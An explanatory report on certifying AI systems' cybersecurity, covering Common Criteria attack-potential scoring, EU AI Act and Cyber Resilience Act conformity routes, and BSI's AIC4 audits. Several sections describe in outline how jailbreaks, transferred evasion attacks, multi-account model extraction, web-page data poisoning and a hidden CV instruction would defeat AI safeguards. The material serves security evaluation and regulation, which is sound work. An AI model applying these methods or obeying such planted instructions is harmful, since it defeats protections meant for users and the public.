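A site visit can show how a developer's staff guard a model, but many attackers never visit the site and instead open an account like any other customer. Evaluators act as these attackers in the vulnerability analysis. Almost any product fails against an attacker with unlimited time and money, so evaluators need a rule for which successful attacks should disqualify a product from certification. Common Criteria bases that rule on attack potential, the score for the effort an attack needs.

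### How hard evaluators look

Common Criteria has five grades of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets out the work and the pass marks below.

| Grade | What evaluators search | Attackers the product must resist | Lowest score a successful attack may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public sources | Basic | 10 |
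| AVA_VAN.2 | Also the manuals, interface descriptions and design | Basic | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Also a selection of the source code, conference papers and theses | Enhanced-Basic | 14 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | All the design evidence and source code, by a method fixed in advance | Moderate | 20 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | The same kind of methodical search | High | 25 |

AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 have the same pass mark, but evaluators are more likely to find a vulnerability at AVA_VAN.2 because they have read the design. At AVA_VAN.3 they follow up anything that looked suspicious earlier, such as a needlessly complicated interface. At AVA_VAN.4 they must write down in advance what evidence they will examine and what kinds of flaw they expect.

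Reading the implementation helps less with a classifier than with a firewall, because nobody can check millions of weights by eye. Evaluators still benefit from having the weights, which they can use to run white-box attacks.

If an attack succeeds but scores at or above the pass mark, the product still passes. The evaluators record the weakness as a "residual vulnerability" in the confidential technical report, so a buyer may never hear about it.

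### Scoring an attack

Evaluators give an attack points for each of five factors and add them up.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; each further month adds 3 until the fourth (13), then 2 until the sixth (17); anything longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
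| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack cannot work) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Restricted knowledge is information that a developer shares under a confidentiality agreement, and critical knowledge is information that only a few people hold. Access is rated easy if the attacker needs it for less than a day, moderate for less than a month, and difficult for a month or more. Specialised equipment includes extensive attack programs that someone must write.

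The Common Criteria illustrate the method with a PIN of four to six different digits. In the worst case the user picks only four, which gives 7 × 8 × 9 × 10 = 5,040 possibilities. Removing 14 simple sequences such as 3456 leaves 5,026. The terminal allows about one guess a minute, so an attacker needs 42 hours on average. A layman could do this without special equipment, and the example gives the attack 1 point. The table seems to give at least 2, because even easy access adds a point. With either score, the PIN would fail at every grade.

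That calculation works because the evaluator knows how many PINs there are. Nobody can count the wordings that might get past a classifier, so the evaluator has to estimate the time from actual attempts.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

The smartcard industry scores an attack in two parts: identification, which is finding the attack and showing that it works, and exploitation, which is repeating it on another card. ENISA asks evaluators to assume that a different attacker does the second part, using a script the first attacker wrote. This separates how hard an attack is to discover from how hard it is to carry out once somebody has published the script.

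Work that takes between a week and a month scores 3 points in identification and 6 in exploitation. Evaluators then add the scores for the two parts. According to *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), the pass marks are 16, 21, 25 and 31, which are higher than in the general method.

A hardware attack can be hard both to develop and to repeat. In a worked example from GlobalPlatform (2025), which uses a similar table for hardware devices with security boxes, the attacker disturbs a device's supply voltage so that it accepts forged firmware. The attack scores 14 points for identification and 14 for exploitation, since someone repeating it also needs devices, tools and some skill.

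Other attacks take almost no effort to repeat. If the first attacker extracts a master key that every card shares, ENISA allows no points for exploitation. The certification body also sets a date when the points for developing a new type of attack expire. After that date, evaluators treat the technique as one attackers already have.

### One jailbreak before and after publication

Suppose an expert finds a universal jailbreak for the invented inference service. Finding it takes three weeks, several customer accounts and a program written to vary requests automatically. The expert then publishes the method, and anyone can copy it into a browser.

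| Factor | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks: 4 | Under an hour: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Access for three weeks: 4 | Access for an hour: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **18** | **1** |

With 18 points, the jailbreak is above the AVA_VAN.3 pass mark of 14, so the service passes and the jailbreak becomes a residual vulnerability. If the jailbreak has 1 point, the service fails at every grade, even though the developer has changed nothing. If the expert publishes the method a week before the evaluation ends, the developer gets no certificate until it blocks the method. If the expert publishes a week later, the developer has a certificate for a service that any layman can defeat.

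With the two-part method, evaluators would see before publication that nearly all the protection came from attackers not knowing the jailbreak. On the smartcard scale, the time to find it earns 3 points and the time to repeat it earns none. Adding the scores together obscures this difference, so a scheme for AI services should publish the exploitation score separately.

The general scale is also too coarse for current safeguards. The two sets of biological safeguards that AISI compared took 10 minutes and more than seven hours to defeat, but both score 0 points for time because both took less than a day. The specimen safeguard requirement set a minimum of 40 hours' work by an experienced attacker. If that attacker counts as an expert, time and expertise together score 7 points, so the service would fail even AVA_VAN.1 unless access or equipment added 3 more.

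### How attacks on learned components score

Attack potential measures the effort an attack requires, not the damage it does, so two attacks with the same score can differ greatly in how much they harm the developer or the public. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems*, from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists eleven impacts, including model leakage, malfunction and bypassed safeguards. Effort is also harder to judge for learned components than for ordinary software.

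Many jailbreaks are evasion attacks on a classifier, but they also have to get the model to comply. A white-box evasion attack on the hypothetical input classifier requires its parameters. Only a few employees can read them, so the attack is rated 11 points for critical knowledge of the target.

An attacker may be able to do without the secret information by developing the attack on a similar model with public weights, then trying it on the real service. If the attack transfers, the 11 points for secrecy fall to 0. The score for access also falls, because most of the work happens on the attacker's own computer. Attacks don't always transfer, so evaluators should test this before they award points for secrecy, much as MindSpore's evaluators did with images from other frameworks.

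In model extraction, an attacker builds an imitation of a model from its answers. Under the daily limit in the invented profile, an attacker with one customer account would need 100 days to collect enough answers. On the general scale, this attack scores 13 points for time and 10 for access, a total of 23. An attacker who poses as ten unrelated customers needs only ten days, which scores 2 points for time and 4 for access. Opening nine more accounts therefore lowers the total from 23 to 6.

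Automated jailbreak attempts take just as little effort, because a program can make thousands of them in an afternoon, and so short a time earns no points. The evaluator should therefore score the fastest attack the service permits across many accounts, including the cost of getting those accounts.

An attacker can poison training data by publishing a few web pages and waiting for the developer to collect them. The hypothetical developer releases a model every eight weeks, so the wait could be nearly two months, which is worth 7 points for elapsed time. But the Common Criteria define elapsed time partly by the effort an attacker has to sustain, so idle waiting should probably add no points. The rating for access is just as ambiguous, because changing a file on the training cluster may require an insider, while publishing a web page requires no one's permission.

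**Weekly updates.** A developer could also argue that its classifiers change too quickly for an attack to finish. Under the methodology, this reasoning is valid for keys. If a key changes every week and the attack takes two weeks, the window of opportunity is "none" and the attack cannot succeed. Unlike a new key, which has no useful relation to the old one, a retrained classifier may have the same blind spots as its predecessor. The hypothetical developer should get credit for weekly updates only if evaluators find that attacks on one version usually fail on the next.

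### When AI supplies the expertise

The scale assumes that skill is scarce. The need for an expert adds 6 points to an attack's score, more than a month of work does. An AI agent that writes attack programs and learns from failed attempts may let a layman carry out the same attack.

If such an agent finds the unpublished jailbreak in a week, using the same accounts for up to a month, time earns 1 point, expertise 0 and access 4. The total falls from 18 to 5 if the agent is an ordinary subscription product, which counts as standard equipment. The total is 9 if the agent needs enough computing power to count as specialised equipment. Both totals are below the lowest pass mark.

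AISI's technique from February 2026 already automates part of this work by generating universal jailbreaks. If someone released a similar tool publicly, a layman might be able to use it without an expert's help.

The methodology has no entry for AI assistance, but under its rules freely distributed tools can make expertise unnecessary. O'Donoghue, who chairs GlobalPlatform's attack experts, lists agentic AI as a new topic under the time needed to find a vulnerability. Agentic AI also belongs under expertise. An evaluator could score an attack twice, once for an unaided expert and once for a layman with the best publicly available agent, and use the lower total. The evaluator would have to name the agent and the date in the report, because a better agent could lower the score within months.

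Evaluators can use the same agents to search more of the product within their budget. This helps them find weaknesses before attackers do, but each weakness they find will also take less effort for an attacker who has the same agent.

### A scoring table for deep learning

An international group is adapting the factors to AI in ISO/IEC 25959, a planned standard on attack potential for deep learning. The project began in September 2025, and ISO/IEC list it as a working draft, so the text can still change a lot. According to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), eight national standards bodies supported the project, and its eight editors come from China, Korea, Japan and the United States.

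Evaluators have to search published research for attacks that might work on a product, and one purpose of the proposal is to reduce this reading. The proposal appears in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (this BSI is the British Standards Institution, not the German agency), which counts about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. At ten minutes per paper, an evaluator would need more than eleven working weeks to skim the adversarial attack papers.

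With a suitable table, evaluators could set aside papers whose attacks need more effort than the evaluation covers. The proposal is to express the factors in terms AI researchers already use, such as white-box or black-box access, GPU time, the number of queries, and whether a person would notice the altered input. It would also relate the four levels of attack potential to the European Union's three assurance levels.

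The standard officially covers image recognition, though it may also be used in other fields. For low-risk personal use, evaluators would concentrate on black-box attacks that need little skill. For an automated checkout, they would try physical attacks, such as a printed patch that makes an expensive item look like a cheap one to the camera. They would add white-box attacks for the highest risks, such as object detection in a self-driving car.

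In the abstract for a talk on 1 October 2026, the project editor described a wider range of threats, including those to large language models and AI agents. The team is now writing realistic attack scenarios. The scores have not yet been tested on a model target of evaluation, though a later project might do this.

Extending the method to language models will take more than new examples. Whether a person would notice the attack matters for a strange patch on a road sign, but it matters less for a customer's request, which usually nobody reads before the classifier does. Reserving white-box attacks for the highest level is also risky if those attacks transfer from public models. An attack that took researchers months to develop may come with free code that runs in minutes. If evaluators exclude the paper because of the development time, they will miss an attack that a layman could use. The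 editors could avoid this by borrowing the smartcard method and filtering papers by the effort needed to repeat the attack.

### The attack that buyers imagine

When evaluators report no exploitable vulnerability, they have searched for a limited time, seldom more than three months even for a smartcard, which a buyer may not realize. If an attack would take longer, ENISA has the evaluator estimate the remaining time from measurements, not from intuition or lucky successes. This is reasonable when a measurement reveals part of a key and the rest can be recovered at a known rate. For jailbreaks there is often no such rate, because one may fail a thousand times and work on the next attempt.

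Evaluators can also dismiss an attack if the operational environment is supposed to prevent it. For example, they can dismiss an attack that requires getting through a locked door, even though a real thief would try the door.

Failed attacks are also hard to interpret. Patel gives the example of a wrong password sent over an encrypted connection, where the recorded traffic shows that the device closed the connection but not why. Similarly, when a classifier blocks a jailbreak, the evaluator can't tell from the refusal alone whether the classifier detected the method or only one clumsy wording of it. Trying many variants and reading the classifier's internal scores, which a real attacker would not see, both help.

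Real attackers also combine weaknesses. O'Donoghue describes an attack on Qualcomm's secure processing environment for phones that used four vulnerabilities. Finding each one would earn only 6 to 8 points on the smartcard scale, but the attacker needed all four. In other cases, one weakness may make another much easier to exploit. In the invented service, a jailbreak alone might produce only harmful text. If a tool also has too many permissions, the jailbreak could let a stranger use a web page to make the model open a customer's files. Evaluators who test the classifiers and the tools separately could miss this attack.

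The invented developer could inform serious buyers more accurately by showing them each residual vulnerability, with its score and date, under a confidentiality agreement. A buyer worried about casual attackers might accept an unpublished jailbreak that scores 18, but a government worried about a foreign intelligence service should not, because such a service can easily spare an expert for three weeks.

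## Using European certification to show conformity with the AI Act

Buyers can decide how much weight to give a certificate, but European regulators sometimes have to give it a fixed legal effect. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, provides for this when an AI system is certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme such as EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme. A developer could therefore use a single evaluation to inform buyers and to meet part of a legal duty, though it may be only a small part.

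### From Article 15 to Article 42

The Act's main product requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Others are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as identifying people from camera images or sorting job applications. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life.

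Article 15's cybersecurity rules require a system to withstand attempts by outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must also take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples (the altered inputs used in evasion attacks), attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. The measures must suit the risks, but the article sets no test or pass mark, so even after extensive work a provider may not know whether a regulator will accept them.

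Article 42(2) reduces that uncertainty with a presumption of conformity. Regulators must presume that a certified system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so one who disagrees has to show why. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42*, the European Commission's consolidated text, attaches several conditions:

- The high-risk system must have a certificate or a statement of conformity, which is a vendor's own declaration under a scheme that allows self-assessment.
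- The scheme must come under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. An American certificate would not qualify, even if European governments recognise it under the Common Criteria arrangement.
- The Official Journal must have published "the references". The wording leaves some doubt about whether this means the scheme or each certificate. The scheme is the more natural reading, and the regulation that established EUCC appeared there in 2024.
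- The presumption applies only "in so far as" the certificate covers the requirements.

Accuracy and robustness are outside the presumption, as are the Act's other duties, such as human oversight.

The presumption took effect before the Article 15 requirements it helps to meet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 42* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. Article 15 was due to apply to Annex III systems on the same day, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, partly because the supporting standards were late. Article 15 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

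### What an EUCC certificate covers

EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". Substantial corresponds to the two lowest grades of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 and 2, and is meant to address attackers with limited skills and resources. High corresponds to AVA_VAN.3, 4 and 5 and is meant to address more capable attackers. EUCC does not allow self-assessment, so a provider that uses it needs a certificate.

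A certificate at the "high" level doesn't necessarily mean that a product withstood expert attackers. The scheme limits the use of the top two grades, so an AI product would normally reach only AVA_VAN.3. The unpublished jailbreak of the hypothetical inference service scored above the pass mark for that grade, so it would not by itself prevent a "high" certificate.

The assurance level "high" is unrelated to the term "high-risk". Article 42(2) sets no minimum assurance level, so a certificate at level "substantial" can support the presumption of conformity. But Article 15 requires measures appropriate to the risks, and a regulator could argue that an evaluation against weak attackers doesn't cover this requirement if strong attackers would target the system.

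The security target matters more than the assurance level. If the target only contains requirements for staff login, encrypted storage and signed updates, the laboratory has checked some defences against ordinary break-ins, but not whether a strange pattern on a T-shirt makes the system misidentify someone. The provider could list the matching requirement and test result for each phrase of Article 15. Any phrase without a match needs other evidence.

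### A certified face-recognition component

Suppose a company sells a system that compares faces at stadium gates with a list of banned spectators, in a country where this is legal. Annex III covers this kind of remote identification but excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as face unlock on a phone.

The company builds its system around a face-recognition component with an EUCC certificate at the substantial level. The component's vendor had it evaluated for door locks, where it compares one face with one stored template. Article 15 applies to the company's use of the component but not to the use for which it was certified.

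On a strict reading, the company gets no presumption of conformity, because Article 42(2) requires the high-risk system itself to be certified and only a component has been certified. The company can still use the certificate as evidence. It could also have the whole system evaluated as a composite product, with the certified component as its base.

Even then, the component's results would support only some of what Article 15 asks for.

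| Article 15 concern | What the component's evaluation might support | What the company still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting ordinary vulnerabilities | Nobody can change the component's threshold without permission | Outsiders cannot change the list of banned people or the camera feed |
| Data poisoning | The vendor controlled who could edit its training data | The data it collected contained no planted images |
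| Tampering with pre-trained components | The component loads only a signed model | The model was sound when the vendor signed it |
| Adversarial examples | Photographs and masks do not pass as an enrolled person | Glasses or make-up do not hide a banned person |
| Confidentiality attacks | A thief cannot read the stored templates | Staff cannot reconstruct faces from the similarity scores |
| Model flaws | The laboratory found no exploitable flaw at a door | The system has no serious flaw in a crowd or in floodlight |

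The adversarial examples a laboratory tests depend on the product's original use. Someone attacking a door lock tries to look like a particular person, while a banned spectator tries not to look like anyone on the list. The second is often easier, and the laboratory that evaluated the lock had no reason to test for it.

The accuracy figures do not carry over either. Suppose the component wrongly matches one pair of different faces in 100,000, which is a very good rate for controlling a door. The stadium compares each visitor with 5,000 banned people, so if the comparisons are independent, an innocent visitor has a 4.9% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰). A crowd of 40,000 would produce about 1,950 false alarms. The company must address this under Article 15's accuracy requirement, and no cybersecurity certificate gives a presumption of conformity with that requirement.

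The certificate doesn't replace the Act's assessment procedure. For biometric systems, a provider that has not fully applied harmonised standards needs a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. The Digital Omnibus added a list of codes that define what each body may assess, including one for remote biometric identification and others for underlying technologies such as image and video processing. A Common Criteria laboratory can do this work only if it has also been designated as a notified body. Where the presumption applies, the notified body should have less cybersecurity evidence to examine.

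The company could also avoid Article 15 for some time. If it lawfully sells one unit before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

### The Cyber Resilience Act as a second route

The stadium company may find it easier to use the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of hardware and software products. Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*, an unofficial copy of the relevant article, sets out the conditions. The product and the manufacturer's processes, such as those for handling vulnerabilities, must meet the law's essential requirements. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. Regulators then deem the system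 to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

The Digital Omnibus copied this rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3). The new paragraph depends on the same conditions as before, although it omits the phrase "in so far as" and so looks more generous than the rule for certificates. The European Parliament and Council explain that they only wanted to make the rule more visible. A manufacturer that ignored adversarial examples could not truthfully declare that it had reached the level that Article 15 requires.

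The manufacturer writes the declaration, and for many products nobody independent has to check it first. A declaration can therefore receive much less outside scrutiny than an EUCC certificate and still have at least as much legal effect. A provider interested only in compliance will probably prefer the declaration, but a buyer worried about capable attackers should still ask for the certificate.

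The two routes can also be combined. The Commission's draft of the law, *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), included a presumption of conformity for products certified under specified EU schemes, and the adopted law has a similar rule. The company could in principle use an EUCC certificate to support its declaration, and the declaration to satisfy the AI Act. However, any test missing from the certificate would still be missing from the evidence behind the declaration.

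Manufacturers have little settled practice to rely on yet. The Cyber Resilience Act's first duties, on reporting, took effect on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). The first European standard to support it followed on 18 November (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). Most of the law applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 of the AI Act starts to apply to Annex III systems.

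### How far the standards reach

In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023), ENISA examined whether existing standards are enough for AI cybersecurity. It argued that AI is essentially software, so general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 can reduce many of its risks if organisations get guidance on applying them to AI. But it found gaps where machine learning differs from other software, such as in tracing the origin of data and components and in testing robustness.

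The first part of that view has held up well, since stolen passwords and badly configured servers threaten an AI developer much as they threaten a bank. The gaps have narrowed since 2023, because ETSI has published its baseline and ISO/IEC has begun to extend Common Criteria to AI. The most relevant new text for the AI Act is prEN 18282, the draft European standard that is the source of the asset list in the modular AI protection profile.

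The scope of prEN 18282, as given in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, lists almost the same attacks as Article 15 and includes objective criteria for judging technical solutions. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, says the draft covers cybersecurity specific to AI systems, "not conventional cybersecurity". A provider that followed it would still need to deal with ordinary break-ins, and an EUCC evaluation is well suited to those. A protection profile that covered both AI-specific and conventional cybersecurity could support certificates for most of Article 15 if it turned the draft's criteria into pass/fail tests.

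On 7 May 2026, the draft went out for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote (CEN, *prEN 18282*, 2026). DIN (2026) published it in Germany in May, and the public comment period there ended on 15 July. CEN's entry shows no later stage and lists the draft as not harmonised, so following it does not yet give a presumption of conformity.

In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the formal vote on AI standards they were accelerating if the enquiry result was positive, and to deal with comments in the next version. If they do this for prEN 18282, providers may have a standard before December 2027, but the first edition could contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

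### A slow certification framework

A scheme written for AI could define what a certificate must cover for each phrase of Article 15. It would have to come through the Cybersecurity Act framework, and the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) describes the implementation of that framework as "stalled". Until such a scheme exists, providers have to fit their systems into EUCC, which was designed for general IT products.

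The Commission's January 2026 proposal would replace the 2019 act. Certification would remain voluntary, but companies could use it more widely to show compliance with EU law. ENISA would normally have 12 months to prepare a new scheme. Companies could also certify their overall cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *EU Commission Proposes Revised Cybersecurity Act to Bolster EU Cyber Resilience*, this would create a presumption of conformity with NIS2, the EU directive on security in important sectors.

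Certification of a whole company would be useful for the hypothetical frontier developer, whose training cluster, backups and staff accounts are too much for one product evaluation to cover. It would not automatically help show conformity with Article 15, which concerns an AI system and attacks on its model. Article 42(2) also refers to the 2019 act by number. A new law normally redirects references to the law it replaces, and this one would need to do so for the presumption of conformity to continue.

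The proposal is still under negotiation, and most of the dispute is about suppliers from countries such as China. Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* reports that several member states questioned whether the EU has the power to act, and considered a political agreement possible before the end of 2026. Karniyevich's *New EU Cybersecurity Package* (2026) gives the Commission's target as early 2027. On 30 November, Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reported, citing Politico, that member states had dropped the plan to designate whole countries as risks. That may remove one obstacle to agreement, but ENISA would still have to write any AI scheme afterwards.

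### The invented frontier model

None of this applies directly to the invented developer's model. A general-purpose model isn't a high-risk system by itself, and neither is a chat service without a high-risk purpose. If the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, Article 55 instead requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attacks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone them.

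Article 42(2) does not extend to Article 55, so an EUCC certificate gives the developer no presumption of conformity with Article 55. The developer can rely on the code of practice for general-purpose AI, including its measures for protecting weights, to show compliance. The code has a weaker effect than a harmonised standard, because codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", as the European Parliament and Council state in the Digital Omnibus. They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. A developer that doesn't follow the code has to show that its own methods are adequate.

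The developer could still give a certificate and the evaluation results to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises such models, as evidence. EUCC certifies products, not online services, so it would fit the inference service poorly, but the weight store is close to an ordinary storage product. The developer would need other evidence for the training cluster and the inference servers, which Article 55 also covers.

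This changes if a customer uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool falls under Annex III, and the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Article 15 covers attempts by outsiders to change the system's output, for example by hiding an instruction in white text in a CV to rank it first. The weight store's certificate is irrelevant to such attacks. The customer has to test the tool itself and will need information from the developer. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer will provide, and allows fines if they don't.

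If the developer sells the same tool itself, the AI Office supervises both the model and the tool. Recruitment tools do not need a notified body, so the developer would carry out its own conformity assessment. An EUCC certificate for the tool might then be the only independent check of its cybersecurity before release. Unlike the stadium company, the developer would gain little from the exemption for older systems, because it replaces the model every eight weeks and each replacement would probably count as a significant change in design.

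## Auditing an AI cloud service against the German criteria catalogue

EUCC fits cloud services poorly, and their customers usually rely instead on an attestation. This is an auditor's report on whether the provider's controls met stated criteria, either on one date or over a period. Germany's BSI extended this approach to AI in February 2021 with its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)*.

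AIC4 sets voluntary minimum requirements for cloud services that use machine learning. Its main purpose is to give customers information they could not get themselves. A hospital that sends scans to an online image classifier, for example, can't inspect the training data or see how the provider tested the model.

### What the catalogue covers

BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, the agency's guide to AIC4, lists the areas the criteria address: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. The criteria apply from development through operation. BSI has no mandate on ethical questions, so it considers bias only where it affects information security. An employer therefore can't use an AIC4 report to find out whether a recruitment tool treats women fairly.

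The catalogue also leaves out ordinary IT security, such as staff passwords and backups. For that it relies on C5, a catalogue for all cloud services that BSI first published in 2016. BSI advises customers to obtain reports on both AIC4 and C5, although a provider could combine AIC4 with a comparable cloud catalogue instead of C5. C5 has legal force in one sector, healthcare. According to the audit firm Rödl & Partner (2025), German law has required cloud services in that sector since July 2025 to have a C5 attestation that covers a period of time, not just a single date.

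The April 2026 edition of C5 has 168 criteria, including new ones on confidential computing and on separating customers from one another, and applies to audits that start on or after 1 June 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. BSI decided not to update AIC4, which dates from 2021, because international work on test criteria and methods was still changing quickly. A provider that orders both audits in late 2027 will therefore have its AI checked against criteria five years older than those for its cloud security.

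BSI is now drafting a broader framework called A5. *A5* (2026), a report by the security consultancy usd, describes a first module that applies to any AI technology or use. BSI published the draft in July 2026 and took comments until 31 August. A5's audit method follows C5's, so the procedure below should remain useful even if A5 replaces AIC4.

### How the audit works

Rödl & Partner's *BSI C5* notes that C5 audits follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than past financial statements. AIC4 audits work similarly. Suppose the invented developer orders an AIC4 audit for its inference service.

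Management starts by describing what the service does, where it runs, which suppliers it depends on, and which controls are meant to satisfy each criterion. This description has much the same role as a security target, except that the developer chooses controls to meet criteria BSI has already written.

The auditor then tests those controls by interviewing staff, reading records, watching people work and repeating some checks. For access control, the auditor might compare the list of employees who left during the year with the list of active accounts. The first edition of BSI's *Cloud Computing Compliance Controls Catalogue (C5)* also allows the use of evidence from other audits.

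The report contains management's description, the auditor's opinion and any exceptions, meaning cases where a control was missing or failed. An exception doesn't necessarily lead to a negative opinion. The auditor may approve everything except one criterion. A customer who asks only whether the developer "has an AIC4 report" could easily miss this.

A type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a specific date. A type 2 report, which is required in German healthcare, also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose the developer introduces a rule on 29 June that two custodians must approve every export of a checkpoint. A type 1 auditor who visits on 30 June can read the rule, confirm that the approval system enforces it, and find nothing wrong. A type 2 auditor covering the whole year takes the list of all exports, picks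 a sample, and looks for two approvals on each. Sampled exports from before 29 June would show up as exceptions.

BSI doesn't choose the auditors, take part in the audits or review the reports. There is no procedure for certifying that a provider meets AIC4. There is also no equivalent of a Common Criteria scheme to check the auditor's work, so the customer has to judge the auditor's competence and independence. BSI recommends that customers request new reports regularly, for instance every year, and analyse them in detail.

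### From a risk register to a report

SR-02, a criterion in the security and robustness area, builds directly on C5. C5 already requires systematic risk management, and SR-02 requires the provider to include AI-specific attacks in it.

The invented developer could document this in a risk register. One entry might describe customers who reword harmful requests to get past the input classifier. It would give the likelihood and likely harm, list the output classifier and weekly retraining as countermeasures, and name the manager who accepted the remaining risk. It would also require staff to review it before every classifier update.

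A type 2 audit over a year would cover 52 updates. The auditor might select ten at random and ask for the dated review, the signature and the test results for each. This sampling finds widespread neglect but can miss occasional lapses. If staff had skipped the review for five of the 52 updates, the sample would have a 33% chance of including none of the five.

A reader of the report would learn that the developer had considered this attack, what measures it took, and whether staff carried out the reviews in the sampled weeks. Under the catalogue's other robustness criteria, the developer must also implement safeguards. BSI expects the report to explain what form of robustness the service has, how far the provider ensures it, and what its limits are.

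The reader still wouldn't know whether a skilled attacker could defeat the classifier, because the auditor sampled reviews and did not try jailbreaks. Suppose the register showed that a third of known jailbreaks succeed and that management accepted this. The auditor would have no reason to record an exception under SR-02, since the developer did consider the attack. The disclosure would help a careful customer, but it would not make the service safer. BSI says it is an open question how far robustness can be audited.

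### Huawei's text-recognition service

The best-documented AIC4 audit of a particular service is that of Huawei Cloud's optical character recognition (OCR) service, which turns pictures of text into editable text. The public account of the audit comes from Huawei's side. The service passed in December 2021, according to MindSpore, the Huawei-led project whose framework also has Common Criteria certificates.

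Huawei's engineers tested OCR models with the project's security tool. They report that a text-box detection model, which locates text in an image, had "just 66%" accuracy under attack. The attacks were a noise test, projected gradient descent, and particle swarm optimisation, which tries many altered images at once and moves them towards the most successful ones. The team then added a detector for adversarial examples and trained on more varied data. It says these techniques identify adversarial examples with over 95% accuracy.

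Huawei has not published enough to verify either figure. The Chinese version of the announcement, MindSpore (2022), puts the first figure at less than 66%. Both versions present that figure as an example of a weakness in most OCR services, so it is unclear whether the model was Huawei's. The Chinese wording of the second figure could also mean that the model read 95% of the malicious images correctly, which is different from detecting that someone had altered them.

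The announcements do not name the auditor or the test images, or state how strongly the attacks altered each image. MindSpore's *Evaluating the Robustness of the OCR Model CNN-CTC* explains how to run such a test, but on a model that reads characters instead of locating them, so it doesn't confirm either figure. In the English version, one figure measures how well a model finds text and the other measures how well a detector spots altered images, so the two shouldn't be read as a before-and-after comparison.

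Even if the 95% figure is correct, a customer would also need to know the rate of false alarms. Suppose the service receives a million images, of which 1,000 are adversarial, and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch 950 attacks and wrongly flag 49,950 ordinary images, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. An attacker who knew about the detector could also design images to fool both it and the OCR model, and Huawei doesn't report testing this.

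The project describes the result as "AIC4 certification", although BSI offers no such certification. The Chinese headline calls it the highest international level of security certification, but AIC4 is a set of minimum requirements. The Chinese version also reports that a Huawei pilot project gave BSI suggestions for the catalogue. Agencies often consult companies this way, but Huawei was then audited against criteria it had advised on. Neither announcement states whether the audit report is type 1 or type 2, so a prospective customer should ask for the report and check that first.

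### Attestation compared with product certification

| | Attestation under C5 and AIC4 | Certification under Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A service and the people and processes that run it, as management describes them | One version of a product in one configuration |
| Freshness | One date, or a period that ended before the report came out | The version evaluated, however long the certificate remains listed |
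| Adversarial depth | The auditor checks how the provider deals with attacks | The laboratory attacks the product, up to a stated attack potential |
| Public detail | The provider decides who gets the report, usually customers under a confidentiality agreement | The certificate, security target and certification report are public |
| Who sets the thresholds | BSI writes the criteria, and the provider makes many of the decisions on how to meet them | The authors of a protection profile, or the vendor if there is no profile |

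Attestation suits frequent releases much better. A twelve-month type 2 report on the invented developer would cover the controls behind six or seven new models and 52 classifier updates. But the auditor checks the release process and only a sample of its results, so the report may contain no exceptions even if the developer follows its process perfectly and releases a weak classifier.

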